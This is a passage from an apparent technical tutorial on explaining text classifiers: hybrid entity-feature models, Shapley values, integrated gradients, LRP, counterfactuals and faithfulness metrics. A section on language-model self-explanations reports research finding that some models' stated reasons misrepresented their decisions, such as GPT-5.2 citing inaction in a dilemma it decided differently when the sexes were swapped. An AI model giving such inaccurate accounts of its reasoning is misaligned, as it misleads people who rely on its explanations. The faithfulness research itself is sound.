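Another method multiplies a word's fixed lexicon score by the average attention the word receives in BERT's first layer. Four Italian speakers rated explanations for 64 sentences from 1 to 5, judging how well three highlighted words accounted for the label, which is a test of plausibility. This method had the highest average, 3.20, compared with 2.95 for the method that changes the scores and 2.62 for attention alone. However, it has a weaker claim to faithfulness, because it does not involve testing whether the word affected the prediction.

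### Sending each text to one of two models

A builder can also keep the readable and the opaque model apart and let only one of them decide each text. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, did this with a linear model and two thresholds. Applied to the news example, their scheme works as follows:

- if the logit from the entity features is at least θ₊, the label is "news"
- if it is at most θ₋, the label is "opinion"
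- otherwise the opaque model decides.

With thresholds of 1 and −1, the example's logit of 1.2 is above the upper threshold, so the readable model labels it as news. BERT does not affect that decision, so there is no side channel and the explanation is complete. If the recogniser missed "Apple", the logit would fall to 0.8 and the text would go to BERT. An error in the recogniser can therefore determine which model labels the text and whether the decision has a readable explanation.

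Wang and Lin define transparency as the share of texts that the readable model handles. They also built a version that uses rules in place of the linear model. Its training minimises

error + α₁ × (number of conditions in the rules) − α₂ × transparency

The builder chooses α₁ and α₂. A larger α₁ keeps the rules short, and a larger α₂ sends more texts to the rules. Training needs only the opaque model's predictions, so the builder doesn't need access to the model's internals.

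How well a hybrid works depends on the data. In a survey about juvenile delinquency, two rules handled 80% of the cases and the combined model was 90.6% accurate, about the same as the opaque model alone. Text was harder, as in a task to predict whether any reader had marked a Yelp review of a doctor as useful. The linear version handled 51.7% of the reviews, with an overall accuracy of 61.3%, and the rule version handled 64.9%, with an overall accuracy of 60.5%. Half of the reviews had been marked useful, so guessing would have been about 50% accurate. One rule labelled a review useful if it contained "age" and did not contain "worth". Anyone can check that this rule applied, but few people would accept it as a reason. Both versions used words as features, and entity features might do better or worse.

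*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) analysed such models mathematically and showed that the best level of transparency lies between the two extremes. At 52% transparency, 48% of the texts still have no readable decision. In the linear version, these are the texts for which the readable model's output is least clear-cut, and they may well include many of the texts whose classification people dispute.

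### Entity features joined to a text embedding

Another common approach is to append the entity features to the text's embedding and use both in every decision. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*, which used features such as readability instead of entities, compared two ways of doing this. One feeds the combined list to a linear layer trained together with the language model, so every feature has its own weight. The other feeds the list to a support vector machine, which here predicts from the similarity between the whole list and the lists for the training texts, so no feature has a single weight even though the features have names.

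With a linear layer, the logit has two parts:

z = w·c + v·h + b

In this formula, c is the list of entity counts, h is the embedding, w and v are their weights, and b is a constant, set to 0 here. Suppose that in the example the entity part is 0.4 and the embedding part is 2.6. The logit is then 3.0 and the probability of "news" is 0.95. Without the entity part, the logit is 2.6 and the probability is 0.93. The readable entity part supplies 0.4/3.0, or 13%, of the logit, and the embedding supplies the other 87%.

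The change from 0.93 to 0.95 makes the entity part look even smaller than 13%, because the logistic curve flattens near 1. The share can also be negative. If the entity part were −0.4, it would be −18% of the score. Using absolute values avoids negative shares, but the 2.6 is the sum of 768 positive and negative terms. If the positive terms add up to 10 and the negative ones to −7.4, the entity part makes up only 2% of the total of all absolute values. A report that gives a percentage should therefore explain how it was calculated.

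Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, distinguish between a readable calculation and readable inputs. The linear layer above has only a readable calculation. They measure reliance on the side channel, here the embedding, by replacing it with values that do not depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. Their score is the share of labels that stay the same. If the embedding's average contribution were 0, the example would have a logit of 0.4 and would still be labelled news, so it would count in the classifier's favour although 87% of its score came from the embedding. With two equally common labels, about half would agree by chance, so a score of 60% would be weak evidence that the readable part matters.

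The score also needs a large enough test set. Debot and Marra give a margin of two percentage points for a score measured on 1,000 cases, but the inequality they use gives about four points.

They tested image classifiers that combine named concepts, such as "gray hair", with a side channel of unnamed numbers. Classifiers trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even in a task where the named concepts were sufficient. The simplest readable calculations sometimes increased this reliance. When the task needed a combination of concepts that a weighted sum could not represent, training put the combination into the side channel. Penalizing reliance on the side channel shifted weight back to the named concepts. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, also restrict the side channel during training and propose another measure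 of how interpretable a prediction remains when it partly depends on the side channel. Both approaches could be applied to text, but these experiments on images do not show how much a language model would rely on its embedding.

### Why the split is not unique

The figure of 13% has a deeper problem. Probes can recover entity types from BERT's vectors, so the embedding may already contain the entity counts. Suppose that only the organisation count c has a weight, and that some direction a in the embedding reproduces it exactly, so that a·h = c for every text. Then for any number δ,

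wc + v·h = (w + δ)c + (v − δa)·h

The right-hand side adds δ to the weight of the count and takes the same amount away from the embedding. Every text keeps the same logit. The example has two organisations, so a weight of 0.2 gives the entity part of 0.4. These versions of the classifier make identical predictions:

| Weight per organisation | Entity part | Embedding part | Logit | Entity share |
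|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 13% |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 67% |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 100% |

The predictions give no reason to prefer one row over another. Which version training produces depends on details such as the random starting weights and any penalty on large weights. Two builders could train equally accurate classifiers on the same articles, yet one could report that names hardly matter and the other that they determine every prediction.

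The versions do differ when the recogniser makes a mistake. If it misses "Apple", the count drops to 1, but BERT still receives the name, so the embedding stays the same. The logit falls to 2.8 with a weight of 0.2 and to 2.0 with a weight of 1.0. The split therefore determines how sensitive the classifier is to errors in the recogniser.

An embedding will rarely encode a count perfectly, but an approximate encoding is enough to make the weights unreliable. The risk is greater with small training sets, because when there are fewer training texts than embedding coordinates, some direction in the embedding will almost always reproduce any given count exactly on those texts, whether or not the embedding encodes it in general. The sets of German texts in *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* contained 76 to 106 items each, while even a small BERT embedding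 has 768 coordinates.

Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (Rügamer, 2023) describes a remedy that leaves the predictions unchanged. After training, the builder runs a linear regression that predicts the embedding part from the readable features, then moves the predicted amount to the features' weights. Suppose the embedding part rises by 0.5 on average for each additional organisation. The weight of 0.2 becomes 0.7, the entity part of the example becomes 1.4, and the remaining 1.6 stays with the embedding and the constant. All the versions in the table give the same corrected weight. For the version with a weight of 1.0, the slope would be −0.3, which again gives 0.7.

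*Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* (2020) had already proved that an earlier form of this correction makes the linear part unique. In *deepregression* (2021), the corrected model recovers a true effect of 2 from 1,000 artificial data points, even though a neural network receives the same input. In an application to real biomechanical data in *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (2024), the neural part had absorbed almost all of the linear effect that the readable part should have shown, and the effect became visible only after the correction.

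The corrected weight is a useful convention, but it does not show how much the classifier used the recogniser's output. It attributes to the organisation count everything in the embedding part that rises and falls with the count. If news items tend to contain both more organisations and the verb "reported", the count's corrected weight includes some of the verb's effect. The correction also becomes meaningless when there are more readable features than texts, which can happen when every name has its own feature. The features can then account for the whole embedding part, and the readable share rises to 100% without any change in the classifier.

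### Testing whether the entity features matter

Because the weights can mislead, a builder should also test what happens when the entity features change. The simplest test replaces each entity feature in the trained classifier with its average over the training data. The average is a better replacement than 0, because a count of 0 is itself information and may make "opinion" more likely. The builder then records how many labels change and how much F1 falls.

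A second test shuffles the features, giving each text the counts of another randomly chosen text. All the counts from one text should stay together, since texts that mention many organisations often mention many places too. Shuffling keeps the counts realistic but breaks their connection with the text. It can still produce odd combinations, such as a twelve-word sentence with nine organisations, so the builder should repeat the shuffle several times and look at some of the labels that change.

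Both tests examine one version of the classifier, and their results depend on how training divided the weight. Changing the organisation count from 2 to 5 adds 0.6 to the logit in the version with a weight of 0.2 per organisation, and 3.0 in the version with a weight of 1.0. The third test avoids this by training a new classifier without the entity features. It shows whether the features supplied anything that the language model could not learn from the text. Training should be repeated with different random starting values, because F1 can vary by a point or so between runs.

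Shuffling and retraining answer different questions, so their results are most useful together:

| Shuffling the features | Retraining without them | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes many labels | Lowers F1 | The features supply information that the embedding lacks |
| Changes many labels | Leaves F1 the same | The classifier uses the features, but the text could replace them |
| Changes few labels | Leaves F1 the same | The features have little effect on decisions |
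| Changes few labels | Lowers F1 | The features may have helped during training, or the difference may be chance |

The third row describes a hybrid in name only, and BERT-WMAL may be close to that. When Polignano and colleagues left out the lexicon, F1 fell by 0.5 to 1.7 points on their three datasets. They did not report a shuffling test, so the model could also belong in the second row.

When features carry similar information, the builder should remove them together as well as one at a time. In R-BERT, removing only one of the two kinds of entity information understated its importance because the other remained. Training a classifier on the entity features alone is also worthwhile. If its F1 is close to the full hybrid's, the builder can drop the embedding, which also removes the side channel.

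None of these tests can show that a classifier ignores names, because BERT still reads them in the text.

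## Producing explanations for a fine-tuned classifier

An end-to-end classifier has no entity features to shuffle or remove, so its builder has to change the text and rerun the model, trace the score back through the network, look up similar training texts, or have a language model write down reasons. Each method explains something different about a decision, so two explanations of the same decision can conflict without either being wrong.

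### Removing one word at a time

The simplest method is occlusion, which removes each word in turn and measures how far the score for "news" falls:

importance of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Here x is the text and f(x) is the classifier's score for it. The running example about Reuters and Apple has twelve words, so occlusion takes 13 runs of the classifier, one on the full sentence and one with each word left out in turn.

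The builder must choose what replaces a removed word. Deleting the word can leave an ungrammatical sentence, so software often substitutes the mask token, the placeholder from BERT's pretraining. But BERT was trained to predict masked words from their context, so masking a word may not remove all the information about it. If the mask comes before "reported on Monday", the model may still infer that the hidden word was a news source.

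Producing an explanation also involves choosing which units of text to score and which model output to explain. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library with ten attribution methods. By default, the library scores whole words, because pieces of words are hard to interpret, but it can also score tokens or sentences. It explains logits rather than probabilities by default, because the probability of one class also depends on the logits of the others.

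Occlusion can miss a word when another word supplies the same evidence. *Generating Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Transformers in Financial Text Classification* (Yang, Kenny and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a report that JPMorgan is "closing in on a deal" and that sources are optimistic about its completion. Removing "closing" barely changes the prediction, because the rest of the sentence still suggests the deal will be completed. Occlusion can also count one effect twice, as with the simplified neuron that responds only when "Reuters" and "reported" appear together. LIME and Shapley values address both problems by removing several words at once.

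### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It approximates the classifier near one text with a small linear model that a person can read:

1. Make N copies of the text, each with a random set of words removed.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that depends on its similarity to the original.
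4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the presence or absence of each word, using at most K words.

The linear model g minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

where z is an altered copy, z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which words it keeps, and D is a distance, usually the cosine distance for text. The weights of g are the explanation. A word that occurs five times gets a single weight, because LIME treats the text as a bag of words.

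The width σ determines which copies count as near the original. In the twelve-word example, a copy missing three words is at a cosine distance of 0.13 from the original, and one missing nine words is at 0.5. With σ = 0.25, their weights are 0.75 and 0.02, so the second copy has little effect on the explanation. With σ = 0.5, the weights are 0.93 and 0.37, and the explanation describes a much wider neighbourhood. σ has no natural value, and changing it can change the ranking of the words by importance.

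LIME takes longer to run when it uses more copies of the text. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. BERT takes longer per copy. Because LIME removes words at random, a second run can give different scores, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling as one source of the method's uncertainty. Using more copies reduces the variation.

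A builder should also check how closely the linear model matches the classifier on the altered copies. If the classifier responds only to a combination of words, the linear model, which adds up separate weights for each word, may fit badly even near the original text. Its weights are then a poor explanation of the classifier's prediction.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were about atheism. Even without the headers, the classifier used the names of people who posted often.

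### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In a text the players are the words, or larger parts, and the payoff is the classifier's score. Suppose a fine-tuned BERT gives the example sentence these probabilities of being news when software masks some of its parts:

| Visible parts | Probability of "news" |
|---|---|
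| Neither | 0.50 |
| Entities only | 0.80 |
| Other words only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.95 |

If the entities are added first, they raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.80, a gain of 0.30. If they are added after the other words, they raise it from 0.60 to 0.95, a gain of 0.35. Their Shapley value is the average, 0.325. The other words add 0.10 if they come first and 0.15 if they come last, so their value is 0.125. The two values add up to 0.45, the difference between 0.95 and 0.50. Occlusion would give 0.35 and 0.15, which is 0.05 too much in total, because it counts the effect of their combination in both values, while the Shapley calculation splits that effect equally between them.

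Using logits instead of probabilities changes the attributions. In logits, the four values are 0, 1.39, 0.41 and 2.94, and the Shapley values are 1.96 for the entities and 0.98 for the other words. The entities' share falls from 72% to 67%. The effect of the combination grows from 11% of the total to 39%, because the logistic curve compresses differences when probabilities are near 1.

With M parts, the formula averages over every set S of parts that leaves out part i:

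φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)!/M!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

The factor in front is the probability that exactly the parts in S come before i in a random order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that only these values satisfy three conditions for a linear explanation. The scores plus a starting value must add up to the model's output. An absent part must get a score of zero. If a model changes so that a part's contribution grows or stays the same in every combination, that part's score must not fall.

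The proof doesn't define "absent". SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, averages the model's output over possible values of the hidden parts. For a sentence, that would mean averaging over everything that could fill the gaps. In practice, software substitutes something simpler, such as the unknown-word token in *More Than Words* (2021). *Why Groups Matter* (2024) calls the version with fixed substitutes "baseline Shapley". Shapley values are therefore unique only after the builder has chosen a substitute. In the example, a different substitute could have changed three of the four probabilities.

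Twelve words have 4,096 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. Kernel SHAP reduces the cost by running the classifier on a sample of combinations and fitting a linear model, much as LIME does. Its weight for a copy that keeps s of M words is

π = (M − 1)/[C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from M. With twelve words, a copy that keeps one word or eleven has a weight of 0.083, about 250 times the weight of a copy that keeps six. LIME gives high weights only to copies close to the full text, and Lundberg and Lee show that its usual settings do not produce Shapley values.

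SHAP also works for hybrids. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP score of a feature is w(x − average of x), where w is the feature's weight and x is its value. The logistic regression over entity counts had a weight of 0.4 for organisations, so the example's two organisations contributed 0.8 to the logit. If the average training text names three organisations, the SHAP score of the organisation count is −0.4. The two values differ because the 0.8 is relative to a sentence that names no organisations, while the −0.4 is relative to an average text. Comparing a hybrid with BERT therefore requires the same kind of reference for both.

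### Grouping words by entity

Dividing a text into entities and other words makes it possible to explain an end-to-end classifier at the entity level without changing it. An entity recogniser finds the names, and the software then hides or shows all the tokens of each name together. For the example, a more detailed division would have five groups: "Reuters", "Monday", "Apple", "Dublin" and the remaining eight words. This would need 32 runs of the classifier instead of 4,096. Grouping the entities by type, with both organisations together, would need only 16.

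Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, describe the method for features in general, applying the Shapley formula to groups instead of single features. Putting 50 features into five groups reduces the number of combinations by a factor of more than 10 trillion. They recommend grouping features by meaning or by statistical dependence, and suggest trying several groupings because there is no standard one. In a long article, the builder could put every mention of Apple into one group, because if only one mention is hidden, the classifier can still use the others.

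Adding up scores for single tokens is a shortcut that can give a different result from scoring a group of tokens directly. Jullum and colleagues proved that the two methods agree if the groups are statistically independent and the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. BERT's attention mixes information between words, so the second condition is unlikely to hold. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 only when "New", "York" and "reported" are all visible. Each word has a Shapley value of 1/3, so adding up the tokens gives "New York" 2/3. Treating "New York" as one group and "reported" as another gives each group 1/2. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores to get sentence scores, which would give "New York" 1/3 in this example.

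Researchers have proposed other ways to handle such groups. *Explaining Black-box Model Predictions via Two-level Nested Feature Attributions with Consistency Property* (2024) jointly estimates scores for sentences and their words so that the two levels agree, and tests this on a BERT model that classifies Amazon reviews. *Shapley Sets* (2023) argues that interacting features should share a single score. All three words in the "New York" example would then form one group, which is accurate but no longer separates the entity from its context.

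An entity-level explanation of BERT omits information that a hybrid based on counts would show. Masking "Reuters" removes both the name and the fact that the text mentions an organisation, so we cannot tell from the 0.325 which of the two the classifier responded to. Replacing the name with that of another organisation would separate them. The explanation also depends on the recogniser. If it misses "Apple", the explanation attributes the company's effect to the other words and understates the role of names. The 0.125 for the other words is a single value for all eight, and none of these numbers shows how BERT combined the parts.

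### Integrated gradients

A builder with access to the model's parameters can use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the input, but the gradient at the input text can be misleading. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is 0, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1.

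Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1.

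For BERT, each xᵢ is one of the 768 numbers in a token's input vector. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of zeros for text. No real word has that vector, but they argue that it works because unimportant words tend to have small vectors. *More Than Words* instead uses the vector of the unknown-word token. Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Usually 20 to 300 points are enough to come within 5% of the exact result, but a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

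The builder can check the attributions by adding them up, since the total should equal F(x) − F(x′). If the output rises by 0.45 from the baseline to the text but the attributions add up to 0.38, the sum approximating the integral needs more points. This check tests only whether the arithmetic is accurate, not whether the baseline was sensible.

The builder must also combine each token's 768 numbers into one score. Adding them keeps the total correct and preserves the sign, so a word can count for or against "news". Another option is the length of the vector, which is never negative. For simpler gradient methods, *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) reports better results with the length than with the average, which ranks words in the same order as the sum.

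Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide the same output differently. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller number throughout the path from baseline to input. Shapley values give each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective. They argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to meet certain conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness under four other sets of conditions.

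One application revealed that a classifier predicting the type of answer a question called for had learned to use the name "charles" as a shortcut for identifying yes-or-no questions.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the logit and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, repeating this until it reaches the input tokens. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, give the basic rule for a linear layer:

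Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢwᵢⱼ/(zⱼ + ε sign(zⱼ))] × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, zᵢwᵢⱼ is neuron i's contribution to neuron j, and ε is a small number that prevents division by values close to zero. If two neurons contribute 3 and −1 to a third neuron with a value of 2 and a relevance of 1, they receive relevances of 1.5 and −0.5, which still add up to 1. In a real network, the constants in each layer absorb part of the relevance, so the token scores do not add up exactly to the logit.

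Attention needs its own rule because it multiplies two computed quantities, the attention weights and the values. Standard LRP treats the weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values. A variant called AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the two, so the queries and keys that produced the weights also receive some. The difference matters for a word that mainly affects where other words attend. In tests of whether the scores pick out the subject of a verb, Arras and colleagues found AttnLRP more accurate than standard LRP on BERT and Llama 3 but, for reasons they do not know, less accurate on GPT-2.

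LRP takes one forward and one backward pass, so it requires much less computation than methods that rerun the model many times, and it needs no baseline text. With two labels, the builder can start from the difference between the logits to explain why the label was "news" rather than "opinion". However, Sundararajan and colleagues showed that two networks with identical outputs for every input can receive different LRP scores. This is a fault if the explanation is meant to describe only how the output depends on the text.

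### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest edit that changes the label. The search looks for a text x′ that solves

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to label(x′) ≠ label(x)

where the distance may be the number of changed words. The builder has to choose this distance and decide which edits to allow.

Replacing "Reuters" with "The Gazette" in the earlier example lowered the probability of "news" from 0.95 to 0.40, so the edit is a counterfactual. Masking all four names in the Shapley example lowered it only to 0.60 and left the label unchanged. The same classifier could produce both results if it treats "The Gazette" as evidence for "opinion" and the mask as weaker evidence. An attribution based on masking could then not show that changing a single name can flip the label.

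Trying every edit takes a lot of computation. With 50 possible replacements for each of twelve words, there are 600 one-word edits and 165,000 two-word edits. Yang and colleagues use a shorter search to explain a transformer that predicts from news reports whether a company merger will go through or remain a rumour. Their method ranks the words by how much the logits change when each is removed, then masks the most important one. A language model proposes words that fit the gap, and the method keeps those that tend to push the classifier towards the other label. It then reruns the classifier and moves on to the next position if the label stays the same. If replacement fails, it can delete or insert words, which tends to produce less natural sentences.

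The language model is there to keep the edits readable. Yang and colleagues give the example of "John loved the film", which could be changed to "John hated the film" or to "John not the film". Both edits might flip a film-review classifier's prediction, but a reader can learn little from the second.

A flipped label can reflect good or bad behaviour. Changing "loved" to "hated" in a film review changes the correct label, so the classifier's label should flip. A sentence about a new office is still news if another paper reports it, so the flip caused by "The Gazette" is an error. The reader therefore has to judge whether the edit changed the correct label. Several edits of the same size may also flip the label, and a report that shows only one can omit a more troubling one.

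### Nearest training examples

An explanation can also consist of the training texts most similar to the text being classified. With a fine-tuned BERT, the builder stores the final embedding of every training text and looks up those nearest to the new text's embedding. These neighbours are only an illustration, because BERT's output layer computes the label without using them.

Halder, Krapac and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Specific Embeddings for Ante-Hoc Explainable Text Classification*, used the neighbours to make the decision. They trained BERT on pairs of texts so that embeddings lie close together if the texts share a label and far apart otherwise. The classifier finds the k nearest training texts and takes the most common label among them. They chose k from 1 to 100 using separate data. On AG News, this method was 93.7% accurate, compared with 93.6% for an ordinary fine-tuned BERT.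 On Yelp reviews with five ratings, it was 69.2% accurate, compared with 69.7%. Classifying a news item against 120,000 training texts took about three milliseconds on a graphics processor.

The nearest neighbours can expose mistakes in the training data. The question "What is the sales tax in Minnesota?" had the label "entity" in a test set, but the classifier predicted "number". One of the question's nearest neighbours, about a future gas tax in California, had the label "number". The classifier had followed its training data, and the labels were inconsistent.

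Finding a text's nearest neighbours does not show why they are close, since the distance depends on 768 unnamed numbers. If the five nearest texts to the running example all mention both Reuters and Apple, either name could be the reason, or neither. Closeness also does not show whether a training text affected the decision. To learn that, the builder would have to retrain without the text, or estimate the result with a method such as influence functions.

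### Extracted rationales

An extracted rationale is a short part of the text that is enough to produce the label. In the usual design, one network selects words and a second network classifies the text from those words alone. Training minimises

classification error + λ × number of selected words

and the builder chooses λ, with a larger value giving shorter rationales. The classifier cannot read the unselected words, which is a stronger guarantee than a coloured list of attributions provides. However, the selector reads the whole text and is itself opaque. It could learn to select "Monday" in every news item and "office" in every opinion piece, so that its choice of word carries the label.

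This design requires a new classifier. In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) instead train a separate explainer for an existing classifier. The explainer produces a mask that scales down each token's embedding without changing its direction. They tested it on a classifier of genetic sequences and found that the masked segments mattered less than the rest. The method is still a proposal for ordinary text. Also, a token can still affect the label if the mask only shrinks its embedding.

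### Reasons written by a language model

BERT produces logits and cannot write an explanation. A developer could give a chatbot the text and BERT's label and ask it to explain the label, but with only that information, the chatbot would be guessing how BERT chose it. A language model that classifies through a prompt can at least be asked to explain its own decision, though recent tests of such self-explanations have given mixed results.

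Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked two older models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to name the word that mattered most to their decision, then hid that word and checked whether the label changed. On AG News, the label changed in 25% of cases for the smaller model and 19% for the larger. When asked to flip the label by changing one word, the models succeeded in only 9% and 5% of cases, respectively.

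A perfect score was impossible because often no single word determines the label. On tweets labelled by sentiment, hiding the word with the largest effect under occlusion changed the smaller model's label in only 34% of cases, compared with 12% for the word the model itself had named. Its explanations were therefore poor even against 34%, which is a fairer benchmark than 100%. Training on explanations built from occlusion helped in most settings. The larger model's success rate at flipping AG News labels rose from 5% to 42%, although the smaller model got worse at naming the most important word in news items.

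Newer models did better in a different test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured whether an explanation helps another model predict how the first will answer a similar case:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% removes 30% of the errors, which is a gain of 0.30. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Self-explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that an outside observer lacks, which is another reason to distrust a chatbot's explanation of BERT's decisions.

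Between 5% and 15% of the self-explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to act. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve. The cases were short descriptions built from a few facts, such as a patient's age and symptoms, so the gains may differ for news articles.

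Asking a model for a reason can also change the label it gives. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points to evidence that asking for reasons can reduce accuracy, and that the same prompt can produce different answers and explanations on different runs. The builder should therefore keep the label and the reason from the same run, and check how often labels change when the prompt doesn't ask for a reason. A written reason is most useful as a hypothesis that the builder can test by editing the input text.

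### What each method answers and costs

Poché and colleagues say the attribution methods in their library typically need 10 to 100 runs of the model or 5 to 20 gradient computations, which takes seconds. That time matters more when a builder wants to explain thousands of texts. A commercial service may return only a label, which rules out some methods.

| Method | Question it answers | Access needed | Cost for one text |
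|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | How far does the score fall without this word? | Scores | One run per word, plus one |
| LIME | Which words matter in a linear approximation near this text? | Scores | Up to thousands of runs |
| SHAP | What does each word add, averaged over all combinations? | Scores | 2ᴹ runs for M words, fewer with sampling |
| Shapley values by entity | What does each name add, averaged over all combinations? | Scores and an entity recogniser | 32 runs for five groups |
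| Integrated gradients | How does the change from a baseline divide among the words? | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 gradient computations |
| LRP | How does the logit divide when traced back through the layers? | All layers | One forward and one backward pass |
| Counterfactual | Which small edit changes the label? | Labels, though scores speed up the search | Tens to thousands of runs |
| Nearest training examples | Which training texts have the most similar embeddings? | Embeddings and training texts | One run and a search |
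| Extracted rationale | Which words are enough for the label? | Ability to train a selector or explainer | A few runs, after training |
| Self-written reasons | Which reason does the model give for its answer? | A model that generates text | One longer answer |

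## Testing whether an explanation is faithful and stable

Two attribution methods can highlight different words in the same sentence, and the highlighting alone does not show which words the classifier relied on. A builder can test an explanation by changing the text, the explanation method or the classifier and checking whether the results fit the explanation.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

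Suppose a fine-tuned BERT gives the running example, "Reuters reported on Monday that Apple will open an office in Dublin", a probability of 0.95 of being news. An explanation highlights "Reuters", "reported" and "Monday". Deleting these three words lowers the probability to 0.60, and keeping only these three gives 0.85. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define two scores for such results:

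comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the highlighted words) = 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35

sufficiency = f(x) − f(highlighted words alone) = 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10

Here f is the probability of the label the classifier gave to the full text. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the classifier needed the highlighted words, and low sufficiency, because those words alone nearly reproduce the decision. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a low score means the words are sufficient. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the classifier became more confident without the highlighted words, which is unexpected if they were the reason for its decision.

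Both scores depend on how many words the explanation highlights, because deleting half of a text lowers almost any probability. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues therefore average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies the same scores to LIME and Kernel SHAP explanations of large language models, using the top 10% to 50% of tokens.

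A score of 0.35 means little until the builder compares it with the score for randomly chosen words. If three random words gave 0.30, the explanation would be only slightly better than chance. DeYoung and colleagues made this comparison for a BERT-based classifier of film reviews, and also measured how well each method's scores matched the passages that people had marked as evidence:

| Source of the word scores | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Match with human markings (1 is perfect) |
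|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME did best on both tests of faithfulness, but its scores matched the human markings barely better than random scores did. Attention matched the markings best but had lower comprehensiveness than LIME. A builder who chose a method by asking readers which highlighting looked right would have chosen attention.

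### Tests that rank explanations differently

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can favour opposite explanations. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.95 if a text contains both "Reuters" and "reported", or both "Monday" and "Dublin", and 0.50 otherwise. The running example contains both pairs.

| Highlighted words | Probability without them | Probability with them alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
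|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reuters", "reported" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| "Reuters", "Monday" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The explanation in the top row has perfect sufficiency, because one complete pair is enough for the label. It has no comprehensiveness, because removing it leaves the other pair in the text. Removing the explanation in the bottom row breaks both pairs, so it scores well on comprehensiveness, but it scores badly on sufficiency because it contains no complete pair. Both explanations omit part of how the classifier works.

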